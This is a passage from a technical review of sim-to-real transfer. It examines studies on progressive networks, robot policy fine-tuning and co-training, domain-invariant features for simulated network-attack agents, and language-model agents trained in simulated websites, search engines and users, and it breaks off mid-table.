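An earlier answer to forgetting was to leave the old weights alone. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) describe fine-tuning as destructive because it discards the function that the network had learned. Their alternative starts with a network trained on one task, called a column, and freezes it. A second column then starts from random weights and learns the new task, with extra connections that let it use the first column's features. Leaving out some details, layer $i$ of the new column computes

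$$h_i^{(2)} = f\big(W_i\,h_{i-1}^{(2)} + U_i\,h_{i-1}^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ are the activations of the old and new columns, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Training changes only the new column's weights $W_i$ and the connection weights $U_i$, so the old column's features are preserved. If an old feature is useless, training can reduce its connection weights to zero. However, the network grows with every task, and someone has to specify which column to use.

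Rusu and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on altered versions of the video game Pong, on other Atari games and on 3D mazes. The table gives median learning scores, which are the average reward during training as a percentage of a new network's. A score above 100% therefore indicates a head start.

| Network | Pong versions | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, training only the last layer | 7% | 21% | 85% |
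| Old network, training every layer | 160% | 110% | 112% |
| New column beside a frozen untrained one | 131% | 95% | 108% |
| New column beside a frozen trained one | 169% | 112% | 115% |

Fine-tuning every layer gave nearly the same median benefit as the progressive network. The main advantage of freezing was that the agent could still play the old game. Some of the progressive network's benefit came from its added size, since even an untrained frozen column helped with Pong. Freezing every layer except the last was much worse than training from scratch, so frozen features can hurt performance when the network can't learn new ones.

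Because the old column stays intact, the researchers could measure how much each layer of the new agent relied on it by calculating how sensitive the chosen actions were to small changes in each column's features. When the new game was a mirror image of Pong, the agent reused the old visual features and relearned the later layer that turns them into actions. When the new game added visual noise, the agent had to learn some new low-level features. When it went from noisy to normal Pong, it reused all of the old visual features.

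If the same asymmetry holds for robots, features learned in a simulator that is cleaner than reality will need more correction than features learned in one that is messier than reality, which would favor randomized visuals. But the games can't establish this because they involve no real cameras.

The method worked on a real Jaco robot arm in *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets* (2016). A network with a frozen column trained in simulation and a small new column scored 34 points. Fine-tuning the simulation column led to a lower score, and training from scratch scored zero.

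### Retraining only the predictions

A recent method applies the same idea to a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train an expert policy in simulation. They then record the expert, weaker policies and random disturbances, and use the recordings to train an encoder $\phi$, a dynamics model that predicts how the encoder's features will change, and reward and value models that score the predicted future. To choose an action, a planner tries many action sequences in the world model and favors those with the highest scores.

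On the real robot, only the dynamics model continues to train. It learns to predict the features that the frozen encoder will produce from later observations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=0}^{T} \big\|\hat z_{t+i+1} - \phi(o_{t+i+1})\big\|^2$$

where $\hat z$ is the prediction and $o$ the real observation. The robot doesn't need to learn from delayed rewards, because each new observation shows how wrong the prediction was.

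The researchers argue that a peg closer to its hole is better than one farther away in both simulation and reality, even if getting it there takes different movements. The value model only has to rank good situations above bad ones, not predict the exact reward. Ordinary fine-tuning requires more of the critic, but a frozen value model can still limit performance if it stops distinguishing good attempts from better ones.

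Levy and colleagues tested the method on inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table, and walking over slippery panels and memory foam. After 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the method typically scored about twice as high as any alternative. Standard reinforcement learning often collapsed during fine-tuning, while a method that used a simulated value function to guide learning avoided collapse but improved more slowly.

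The comparison on the arm tasks was uneven. The standard methods had 20 real demonstrations, which the basic version of the new method did not use, but they received a reward only for success. The new method could use a reward model from simulation that also scored partial progress. In the walking tasks, all the methods used that reward model, and the standard ones still improved little or not at all. The comparison did not include the delayed policy updates that As and colleagues recommend, which might have helped the standard methods.

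The method depends on broad simulated training. In a simulated test of peg insertion, the full system succeeded 90% of the time, but only 10% when it was trained on the same amount of data recorded from the expert alone. Coverage matters here too because a planner evaluates many bad actions, so the world model has to predict what happens after mistakes that an expert rarely makes.

### A head start with few real demonstrations

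*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, by Kripner and Straka (2026), tests whether training on simulated data still helps after fine-tuning on real data. It uses imitation learning, so there is no reward or critic that could damage the policy. A cheap robot arm must move a chess king between two named squares. The policy is a version of π0.5, a large model that takes images and written instructions and outputs movements.

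One group of policies trained on 10,000 simulated demonstrations and then on real ones. The other group started from the original π0.5 and trained only on the real ones. The table shows how many of 25 real trials reached each stage, with the simulation-trained policy listed first in each pair.

| Real demonstrations | Fine-tuning updates | Touched the king | Gripped it | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
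| 32 | 2,000 | 25 vs. 6 | 12 vs. 0 | 7 vs. 0 |
| 128 | 45,000 | 25 vs. 15 | 24 vs. 8 | 18 vs. 2 |
| 256 | 15,000 | 25 vs. 23 | 23 vs. 13 | 14 vs. 5 |
| 256 | 45,000 | 25 vs. 23 | 22 vs. 17 | 14 vs. 10 |
| 256 | 75,000 | 25 vs. 24 | 23 vs. 15 | 17 vs. 10 |

The difference between 18 and 2 successes in 25 trials is very unlikely to be chance, although Kripner and Straka trained only one policy per setting and call their results partial. The difference between 14 and 10 could easily be chance. The policy seems to have learned to find the right square in simulation, since it touched the king every time even with 32 real demonstrations. With 256 demonstrations, the other policies had learned that too, and the remaining difference was mostly in gripping and placing the piece.

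The head start therefore shrinks as real data accumulates. An experiment within the simulator showed a similar effect. After 10,000 chess demonstrations, a version of π0.5 without its earlier training on data from other robots succeeded about as often as the version with it (59.5% against 60.2%). Earlier training can stop affecting success if the new data teaches the same things.

These results show that the policy kept something useful from simulation, or at least that simulation gave it a better starting point. Because the vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, they can't show whether visual features survive training on real data. The researchers also don't report testing the fine-tuned policies in the simulator again, which would have shown whether they kept their original ability there.

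### Choosing when to leave the simulator

More training in the simulator may also make an agent a worse starting point for training on real data. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) raises this concern while describing an entry to the LeHome Challenge, a contest in folding clothes with two robot arms. Larchenko used reinforcement learning to train the policy repeatedly on the better actions from its own attempts, and it placed first of 62 teams in the simulated round. For the final on real robots, he fine-tuned it by imitation and placed second.

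He started training on real data from a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), but not the latest, because he judged the latest checkpoints to be the most specialized to the simulator's images. His evidence for overfitting was the policy's sensitivity to a small change in image processing. The policy normally received camera images shrunk directly from 640 by 480 pixels to 224 by 224. When he shrank them to 320 by 240 first, the final images looked almost the same to the human eye, but success in simulation dropped significantly.

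The network's additional outputs, such as predicted task progress, also differed enough between the two kinds of image to tell them apart perfectly. This shows that the network was sensitive to rendering details, but not that the sensitivity grew late in training or that the earlier checkpoint transferred better. Larchenko calls his report a case study and ran no controlled comparison of starting points. Fine-tuning several checkpoints on the same real data would test his choice of checkpoint.

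He also kept successful simulated episodes as 10% of the fine-tuning data, partly to prevent forgetting, so the policy trained jointly on simulated and real data.

### Features before and after real training

A policy can fail completely and still have good features if fine-tuning damages only its last layer and leaves its encoder almost unchanged. Success rates therefore can't show whether features were lost or kept, even when a study uses them for that purpose. For example, in a passage on "representation transfer" for a two-armed robot with touch sensors, *VT-Refine* (2025) reports that success rates fall by about 5–10% when a policy moves from reality to simulation, and usually fall less when it moves back.

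As and colleagues measured the critic's errors during fine-tuning, but only in simulation, and did not examine the policy's features. Levy and colleagues examined a network's features before and after it trained on data from a real robot. On a held-out recording of a slippery walk, the dynamics model's prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019. They also converted the predicted features into positions of the robot's front left foot. Before training on real data, the model predicted that the foot would hold. Afterward, it correctly predicted the slip.

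This shows that real data corrected the model's predictions of motion. It doesn't test whether the encoder's features would survive training, because the encoder was frozen. The researchers did check that the frozen features worked on real images. A separate network could reconstruct recognizable camera images from them, and the value model's estimate rose during a successful peg insertion and dropped sharply when the robot let go of the peg in another attempt. The encoder for the arm tasks included an image network trained before the simulation, so some of this ability may have come from that earlier training.

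In the most informative test, Levy and colleagues let the encoder train on real data too, and the robot lost all of its performance. They attribute this to the frozen reward and value models, which received features unlike those used to train them. The navigation agent of Monaci and colleagues failed in a similar way when its old memory and policy received features from a new encoder.

Such a failure doesn't mean that the encoder lost information. Suppose the old value model computes $w^\top z$ from the features $z$, and fine-tuning rotates the features to $z' = Rz$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. A newly trained probe with weights $Rw$ recovers exactly the old value, because

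$$(Rw)^\top (Rz) = w^\top R^\top R z = w^\top z$$

All the information has survived, but in a form that the rest of the agent can't use. The old value model still uses $w$, so it now computes $w^\top Rz$, which can be completely wrong.

A probe trained after fine-tuning tests whether the encoder still holds the information, while reusing a probe trained before fine-tuning also tests whether the information kept its form. Monaci and colleagues trained a new pose probe for each encoder, so its nearly unchanged score after fine-tuning between simulator settings shows only that the information survived. Running both kinds of probe on the same real images, before and after a trainable encoder learns on a real robot, would show whether the information and its form each survive real-world training.

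## Training on simulated and real data together

Fine-tuning switches a policy from simulated to real data partway through training, and the policy may lose some of what it learned before the switch. Co-training uses both kinds of data throughout, which raises the question of whether the policy should represent simulated and real images identically.

The main study on this question examines diffusion policies that learn by imitation, so most of the evidence here does not come from reinforcement learning. A diffusion policy turns random numbers into a short sequence of movements by removing noise in steps. In training, the computer adds noise to a demonstrated movement, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy movement and the observation.

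Identical representations do no harm if a scene requires the same action in simulation and in reality. But if a block needs a push of 2 newtons in the simulator and 3 newtons on the real table, an encoder that gives both scenes the same features prevents the policy from matching the push to the scene. With completely unrelated features, the policy can learn both pushes, but it learns nothing about the real table from the simulated data.

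### The weight on real data

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, describe this trade-off mathematically. Co-training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_w = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

where each loss is the average squared error in predicting the noise, and the mixing ratio $w$ is the share of training examples that come from real data. Because the simulated dataset is usually much larger, a small $w$ can still favor real data. With 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, $w = 0.016$ treats all demonstrations equally, while $w = 0.1$ gives each real one almost seven times the weight of a simulated one.

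The policy with the lowest possible loss blends two predictions, one learned from the real data alone and one from the simulated data alone. The weight on the real prediction is

$$\hat{w}_{\text{real}} = \frac{w\,p_{\text{real}}(a, z)}{w\,p_{\text{real}}(a, z) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{sim}}(a, z)}$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of the current observation and $a$ is the partly denoised action. The density $p_{\text{real}}$ measures how closely the real examples match $z$ and $a$, averaged over the dataset, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ does the same for the simulated examples.

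Suppose $w = 0.1$ and the robot is in the real world. If the encoder puts simulated and real observations in separate regions, which Lei and colleagues call the disjoint case, no simulated example resembles the current observation. Then $p_{\text{sim}}$ is close to 0, the weight on real data is 1, and the simulated data doesn't affect the policy's actions, however much of it there is.

In the overlapping case, the encoder gives matching scenes identical features. If the two densities are also equal, they cancel and the weight on real data is $w$, or 0.1. As the noise decreases, the partly denoised action moves toward one of the two pushes and the weight shifts accordingly, so the policy produces one push instead of averaging them. A policy that fit the data perfectly would push the real block with the simulator's 2 newtons about nine times in ten.

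Structured alignment lies between these extremes. The features are close enough for simulated examples to help but far enough apart for real ones to dominate. If $p_{\text{real}}$ is 36 times $p_{\text{sim}}$, for example, the weight on real data is $3.6/(3.6+0.9) = 0.8$, and the weight on simulated data is 0.2. The policy most needs extra data in situations that no real demonstration covers, and there $p_{\text{real}}$ falls and the weight shifts toward the simulator.

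The formula takes the features as given, so it doesn't predict which of these cases training will produce. Lei and colleagues first checked it on a toy problem in which they could set the features themselves. They trained a small network to turn three numbers into two, using about 3,000 source examples and about 30 target examples that covered only part of the range. When the two sets of inputs were far apart, the network memorized the target examples. When they coincided, its answers were scattered between the two domains. At an intermediate distance, it reproduced the target pattern well, even in places without target examples.

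The distance between the domains explained about 50% of the variation in the network's error, and the mixing ratio about 20%. These shares depend on which distances and ratios the researchers tried, so they don't carry over to robots.

### Features that align but remain distinguishable

In their robot experiments, Lei and colleagues used three tasks: assembling a nut, hanging up a mug and tidying a mug away. Each task had 50 human demonstrations from the target domain and about 3,000 synthetic ones that a program generated from 50 human demonstrations. The target was either a real robot arm or a second simulator that differed from the first in appearance, physics or both. They tried eight mixing ratios from 0 to 1 and trained the encoder and policy together. When the target was the second simulator, ratios between 0.016 and 0.3 gave the best results.

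The measure of alignment was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one cloud of feature vectors has to move to match the other. It serves a similar purpose to the entanglement score for randomized visuals. Policies with better-aligned features generally succeeded more often. The correlation between alignment and success was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, both on the real robot and in transfer between simulators that differed in appearance.

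This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mixing ratio affects both alignment and success. A policy trained almost entirely on 50 real demonstrations is unlikely to align its features with simulated ones, and it also performs badly because it has too little data. Lei and colleagues therefore changed the alignment more directly, by adding a loss that trained the encoder to keep the domains apart. Average success between simulators fell from 52% to 47%, with a drop in all three tasks. This supports a causal role for alignment, but the drop is small, and an extra loss can also hurt performance by interfering with the encoder's learning of the task.

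Even when the simulated and real features looked well aligned, a small classifier could identify their domain with nearly 100% accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers normalized each domain's features separately before computing the distance they used to measure alignment. If that step subtracted each domain's average, as normalization usually does, the distance would not include a constant offset between the domains, though a classifier could still easily detect it. Such an offset could be useful because it would let the policy treat the domains alike in most respects while still distinguishing between them.

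When the simulators differed only in physics, the correlation between alignment and success could become negative. In two of the three tasks, policies trained with these simulators did worse than policies whose simulators differed in both physics and appearance. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policies having trouble telling two similar-looking environments apart. But they report that the classifier could separate the domains in every setting. If so, the features contained the information needed to distinguish them, and the policy either didn't use it or couldn't use it well.

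In another experiment, the researchers varied the pressure to align features through adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to identify the domain while the encoder learns to mislead it. Moderate pressure brought the features closer while keeping them distinguishable. Strong pressure made them hard to distinguish, and closer alignment was then associated with lower success. The researchers class the policies trained without any pressure as mostly disjoint, yet they mainly argue that ordinary co-training can reach structured alignment by itself, so the boundary between disjoint and structured alignment is evidently loose.

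### Why a policy needs to know where it is

An earlier study gives clearer evidence that a policy's ability to distinguish simulation from reality can matter. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion policies to push a T-shaped block to a target position. People demonstrated the task on the real robot, and a planning program generated the simulated demonstrations.

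Wei and colleagues trained probes to tell simulated from real inputs. Across four policies, the probes were 100% accurate on the encoder's output and 74% to 93% accurate on the activations just before the policy's output. They conclude that the policies learned to keep this information because they needed it. However, they report no probe on an untrained network or on a policy whose two domains had the same physics, so their conclusion lacks a control.

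Their test between two simulators is more convincing because it varied appearance and physics separately. When the physics differed, making the simulators look identical lowered the success rate, and giving the policy a label identifying the simulator restored it. When the physics was the same, making the simulators look identical raised the success rate. Both results are what we would expect from the example with the two pushes, because a visible difference helps only when the domains require different actions. Otherwise it makes the simulated data harder to use.

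The practical advice is to match the simulator's physics to the real world as closely as possible and to label the data as simulated or real. Removing the physics difference made the policy 15.5% better, while perfect rendering without a label made it slightly worse. Wei and colleagues warn that matching the physics may matter less in tasks where the robot grips the object firmly.

### How simulated data helps on the real robot

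The table shows how many of 20 real trials succeeded with real data alone and with the best co-training mixture Wei and colleagues found.

| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best co-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |

With 150 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without simulated data, so co-training had nothing to add.

Wei and colleagues suggest that simulated data helps policies in the real domain, even if they act differently there than in simulation, by filling gaps in the real demonstrations. To test this, they took each movement that a policy made on the real robot and looked for the most similar examples in the training data. Most of the matches were real, though in occasional stretches they were mostly simulated. They find the majority of real matches notable because the policy had ten times as many simulated demonstrations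 as real ones. But this result is less surprising than they suggest, because the mixing ratio was 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the examples the policy trained on were real.

They also measured how the policy's error on new data from the target simulator fell as the datasets grew:

$$\text{test loss} \propto N_{\text{sim}}^{-0.332}\; N_{\text{target}}^{-0.397}$$

Doubling the simulated data cuts the loss by about 21%, and doubling the target data cuts it by about 24%. A simulated demonstration costs far less than a real one, so adding simulated data is good value at first. But success rates leveled off as the researchers added more of it, and only more target data raised the maximum success rate.

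In both studies, co-training worked better than training on simulated data first and then fine-tuning on target data. In Lei and colleagues' simulator-to-simulator tests, co-training succeeded 92.5% of the time on the nut task, compared with 77% for fine-tuning. The rates were 49.5% and 21.5% for tidying the mug, and 26% and 22.5% for hanging it up. Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a co-trained policy on real data and saw no consistent benefit.

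### Aligning the features and labeling the domain

Existing co-training methods usually either align the features of simulated and real data or preserve the difference between the two domains. Lei and colleagues did both by training the encoder to mislead a domain classifier, as in adversarial training, and giving the policy a label that identifies the domain. The aligned features can then represent what simulation and reality have in common, while the policy uses the label to choose actions for each domain.

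During training, the label is missing 20% of the time, so the policy also learns to act without it. On the robot, the method mixes the two kinds of prediction:

$$\tilde{s} = (1+\lambda)\,s(\text{label}) - \lambda\,s(\text{no label})$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the policy just uses the label. With the recommended $\lambda = -0.5$, it averages the two predictions, so it draws more on what it learned from the simulator. A positive $\lambda$ exaggerates the difference between the domains, which Wei and colleagues found didn't help.

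The researchers tested each method on the real robot at mixing ratios of 0.016, 0.1 and 0.3, with 30 trials per task and ratio. The average they report uses the best ratio for each task, while the last column below averages over all three ratios.

| Training | Best ratio per task | All three ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 28% | – |
| Plain co-training | 51% | 39% |
| Alignment by optimal transport | 48% | 39% |
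| Adversarial alignment | 48% | 38% |
| Domain label | 51% | 40% |
| Adversarial alignment and label, $\lambda = 0$ | 62% | 52% |
| Adversarial alignment and label, $\lambda = -0.5$ | 70% | 54% |

Optimal transport pairs simulated examples with real ones and makes their features more similar. Neither alignment method improved on plain co-training by itself, and the label alone made almost no difference, but combining alignment with the label helped.

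The paper's headline gain of about 20% is in percentage points. The success rate rose from 51% to 70%, a relative improvement of 37%. That higher rate is about 74% in the paper's text but 70% in its table. Choosing the best ratio after seeing the real trials inflates the results of every method, including plain co-training. Averaged over all the ratios, the gain is 16 points. With 270 trials per method, chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain this gain, though another training run could give a different result.

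### Reinforcement learning with real demonstrations as an anchor

The policies so far only imitated demonstrations. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, add practice in the simulator with a method called RL-Co. It starts with ordinary co-training on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. Reinforcement learning in simulation then improves the policy, but every update also includes a loss for departing from the real demonstrations:

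$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

The second term is meant to prevent forgetting, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Shi and colleagues tested the method on π0.5, the model from the chess experiment, and on OpenVLA, another large model of the same kind. The table gives success rates on a real robot arm.

| Model and training | Pick and place | Push cube | Open drawer | Close drawer | Average |
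|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, real data only | 6.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 10% | 9.1% |
| OpenVLA, co-training | 23.4% | 51.7% | 0% | 85% | 40.0% |
| OpenVLA, RL-Co | 57.8% | 68.3% | 35% | 95% | 64.0% |
| π0.5, real data only | 71.9% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 26.7% |
| π0.5, co-training | 68.8% | 10.0% | 10% | 95% | 45.9% |
| π0.5, RL-Co | 81.3% | 18.3% | 65% | 100% | 66.1% |

RL-Co did best in every column for both models. The researchers tested only one trained policy per setting, with about 60 trials for each of the first two tasks and 20 for each drawer task. The rise from 2 to 13 successes in 20 attempts at opening the drawer is convincing, but the rise from 68.8% to 81.3% in picking and placing could be chance.

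Shi and colleagues tested whether RL-Co did better only because reinforcement learning produced better simulated data than the synthetic demonstrations. They recorded a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the drawer task, then trained π0.5 to imitate the recordings along with the same real demonstrations, using about as much simulated experience as RL-Co. The resulting policy opened the drawer 20% of the time, compared with 65% for RL-Co, so practicing in the simulator evidently had a benefit that imitating the recordings did not provide.

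The real demonstrations were also essential. Removing them from the reinforcement learning stage substantially lowered the success rate in picking and placing, and removing them from both stages reduced it to 6.3%.

The reinforcement learning stage collected all its new experience from simulated images, so it could help the real robot only if the policy treated simulated and real scenes as somewhat similar. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how similar the policy's features were for the two kinds of scene. During this stage, they also froze the part of π0.5 that processes images and text, so that model's gains came from changes to the part that produces actions.

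*VT-Refine* trained a policy to assemble parts with two arms, first by imitating 30 real demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning in simulation, with no loss on real data in the second stage. Across five parts, average success on the real table-top robot rose from 50% to 85%. The policy's camera input was a colorless cloud of 3D points, and the researchers had carefully matched the simulated touch sensors to the real ones. When simulated and real inputs differ so little, a policy may have less need for a loss on real data, but neither study tested this.

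### Domain-invariant features in network security

Adversarial training aims to produce domain-invariant features, which are the same wherever the input comes from. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested such features on reinforcement learning agents that attack simulated computer networks. An agent trained in one simulator, CyberWheel, had to work in two others without further training. The researchers leave full tests on emulated networks to future work.

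The simulators describe networks in different formats, so a hand-written program translated every observation and action into a common format. An adversarial encoder was then trained to make observations from both simulators indistinguishable. The table shows how often the agents won in CyberWheel and in NetSecGame, the more similar of the two new simulators.

| Agent's input | CyberWheel | NetSecGame | Gap |
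|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | 8.2 points |
| Translation | 99.1% | 47.4% | 51.7 points |
| Translation and adversarial encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 15.3 points |

The gap between the agent's scores in the two simulators shrank by 70%, from 51.7 to 15.3 points, only because the agent got 38.6 points worse in the simulator it trained in. It also did slightly worse in the new simulator, though the 2.2-point difference is small enough to be chance. Saika and colleagues highlight the smaller gap as evidence that the encoder's representation holds up across simulators. But by that measure, the agent without any translation would be the best of the three, because it does almost as badly in one simulator as in the other.

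The encoder seems to have removed information that was valuable in CyberWheel and nearly useless in NetSecGame. Removing it made the agent more consistent but no better at the new task.

In CyberBattleSim, whose format differs much more from CyberWheel's, the agent won none of its episodes with translation alone and all 20 with the encoder. Without the encoder, it did almost nothing, because the same position in its input meant different things in the two simulators. The adversarial part may not explain all of the improvement, since the encoder also learned to preserve enough information to reconstruct its input and to bring the two simulators' average features together. The study doesn't test these parts separately.

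Even this encoder did not make everything invariant. The inputs that mark the agent's goal bypass it, because adversarial training would otherwise suppress them.

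## Language-model agents trained in simulated environments

Simulators can also imitate software and people. A language-model agent is a text-generating model connected to tools. It writes an action, such as a search query or a click, and a program carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before acting again. One network therefore acts as both encoder and policy, and the accumulated text serves as its memory.

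Engineers simulate these environments for much the same reasons they use simulators in robotics. On a live website, an agent can disturb other users, the site is hard to reset after a failed attempt, and few sites report whether a task succeeded.

| What the simulator replaces | How it works | Kind of fidelity | Common shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and tools | A program imitates them | Appearance (page layout) and motion (what each click changes) | Placeholder files, no payments |
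| A user | A language model plays the person | Task (other people) | Users who cooperate and give every detail at once |
| The environment's replies | A language model writes the search results, tool output or next page | Motion and sensing (what follows an action, and what the agent gets to read) | Invented facts, forgotten earlier steps |

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, but only some of the tests used live websites, a real search engine or real people.

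### Copies of websites

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent rebuild websites from screenshots, each with working code and a database. On average, a copy took 83.5 minutes to build and cost $3.60. Because the researchers controlled the database, a short program could check whether an agent had completed its task. Human raters found that 90% of the copies' functions worked, but that the checking programs were right only 76% of the time.

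Two small models attempted tasks on 97 of the copies, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on its successful attempts. This simple method is related to reinforcement learning, but it ignores failures instead of penalizing them. On 220 tasks on live websites, Qwen3-4B's successes rose from 29 to 45 after this training, and Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 25 to 54.

Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller on the web than in robotics if a copy of a website behaves like the original. They did not vary the accuracy of the copies to test this. They compared their method with one that trains on the original sites, but that method also used different tasks and a language model as judge.

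*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on raw synthetic websites with a method that verifies the sites first. The agent trained on verified sites scored 6.2 to 16.5 points higher on three outside benchmarks. The full method also seems to change the rewards, so verification may not account for the entire improvement.

### A language model in place of Google

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions with a search engine. A second language model simulated the search engine during training, writing five short documents for each query. Every agent used Google during testing.

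The researchers had fine-tuned the simulator on queries and documents from a real search engine. By changing one word in its instructions, they could make it write useful documents or noisy ones that didn't help. The chance of noisy documents at training step $i$ of $m$ was

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where $p_s$ is the chance at the start and $p_e$ the chance at the end. Halfway through training, the fraction is $(2-1)/3$, so two thirds of the increase comes in the second half. The agent first learns how to search at all, then how to cope with bad results.

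The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions, for agents that all started from Qwen-2.5-3B.

| Size of the simulator (parameters) | Instructions only | Fine-tuned on real searches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| 7 billion | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| 14 billion | 31.5% | 34.5% |

The same model scored 8.8% without reinforcement learning and 32.8% when it trained with Google. Even the crudest simulator therefore produced most of the improvement, and the best one added five more points. Sun and colleagues didn't measure each simulator's fidelity directly. They note that larger simulators also separated useful documents from noisy ones more clearly, so realism may not be the only reason for those five points.

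Agents trained with the best simulator beat agents trained with Google for all six starting models, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The gradual increase in noisy documents probably explains this advantage; realism can't, since Google was the real environment. When the chance of noisy documents stayed at 50% throughout training, the Qwen-2.5-3B agent scored 32.6%, about the same as after training with Google.

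Unlike Google, the simulator also had the question and the correct answer in its instructions, so it could return a helpful document even for a badly worded query. An agent could therefore learn to search carelessly, although the scores on Google suggest that any such habit did little harm.

Simulated search results can even be deliberately false. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how search engines, terminals, phones and other environments respond. The team then used the model to simulate searches in invented worlds, including one where 430 people have moved to Mars. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to confuse what it reads there with facts about the real world. The simulated search engine still behaves like a real one, and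 the team reports that agents trained this way improved on real searches.

### Generated web pages and tool replies

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system that generates whole tasks. Its simulator is a language model fine-tuned on recorded interactions. After each action, the simulator reasons about what should happen, then writes the next state and the reward. It leaves out details the agent doesn't need, so a shop page becomes a plain list of products and buttons.

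The simulator also writes variations of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$. This is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the method favors tasks that the agent completes about half the time.

The researchers tested agents on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and realistic websites (WebArena-Lite). All three benchmarks run in their own software, so the results show transfer from a generated imitation to the environment it imitates, but they don't show transfer to the live web. The table gives scores for an agent that started from Llama-3.1-8B.

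| Reinforcement learning | Interactions with the benchmark | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the benchmark | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| In DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| In DreamGym, then in the benchmark | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

DreamGym's count of zero real interactions excludes the recorded interactions used to train its simulator. Chen and colleagues describe training in DreamGym as on par with training in WebShop and ALFWorld themselves, which slightly overstates the results. Across the two benchmarks, three starting models and two learning algorithms, training in DreamGym alone did worse in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 1 to 9 points. DreamGym works better as a first stage of training. Agents that trained there and then had 5,000 further interactions in the benchmark beat agents trained in the benchmark from scratch in 9 of the 12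 comparisons.

On WebArena-Lite, ordinary reinforcement learning hardly worked, and DreamGym alone reached success rates of 9.1% to 14.5%. The paper's text puts these rates above 30%, but its table contradicts that.

When the simulator wrote its replies without reasoning first, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8%, and a judging model found more factual errors in the replies. Success fell almost as far, to 57.3%, when the simulator stopped writing new tasks, which makes the agent's practice less varied but the replies no less accurate. Variety therefore seems to matter here about as much as accuracy.

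The Qwen Team measured how well two simulators predicted the replies of real environments. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.8 out of 100 and Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7. The team then used each to train the same agent on simulated office and computer tasks, such as scheduling and sorting email. On one benchmark of such tasks, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 66.7 with Qwen3.6-Plus and to 69.7 with Qwen-AgentWorld. On another, it fell from 47.9 to 47.8 with Qwen3.6-Plus but rose to 55.0 with Qwen-AgentWorld. This is fairly direct evidence that a more accurate simulator trains a better agent, although two simulators are too few to show how much the agent improves as accuracy increases.

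When the better simulator imitated tools such as databases and file systems, training in it lowered the agent's score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised it on another from 21.5 to 24.6. The team then gave the simulator instructions for each task, including which errors to inject and which results to withhold, and the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. The team concludes that the simulator had lacked the information to respond faithfully. But the instructions also made the practice tasks harder, which may itself have raised the scores.

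### Simulated users and real ones

Language models playing customers are easier to serve than people are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks, always with the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once and complain less when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing the model that played the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

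In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined what an assistant learns from simulated users. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user between them. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a person. The other was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had sent to chatbots. Two judging models scored each conversation to provide the reward.

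Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
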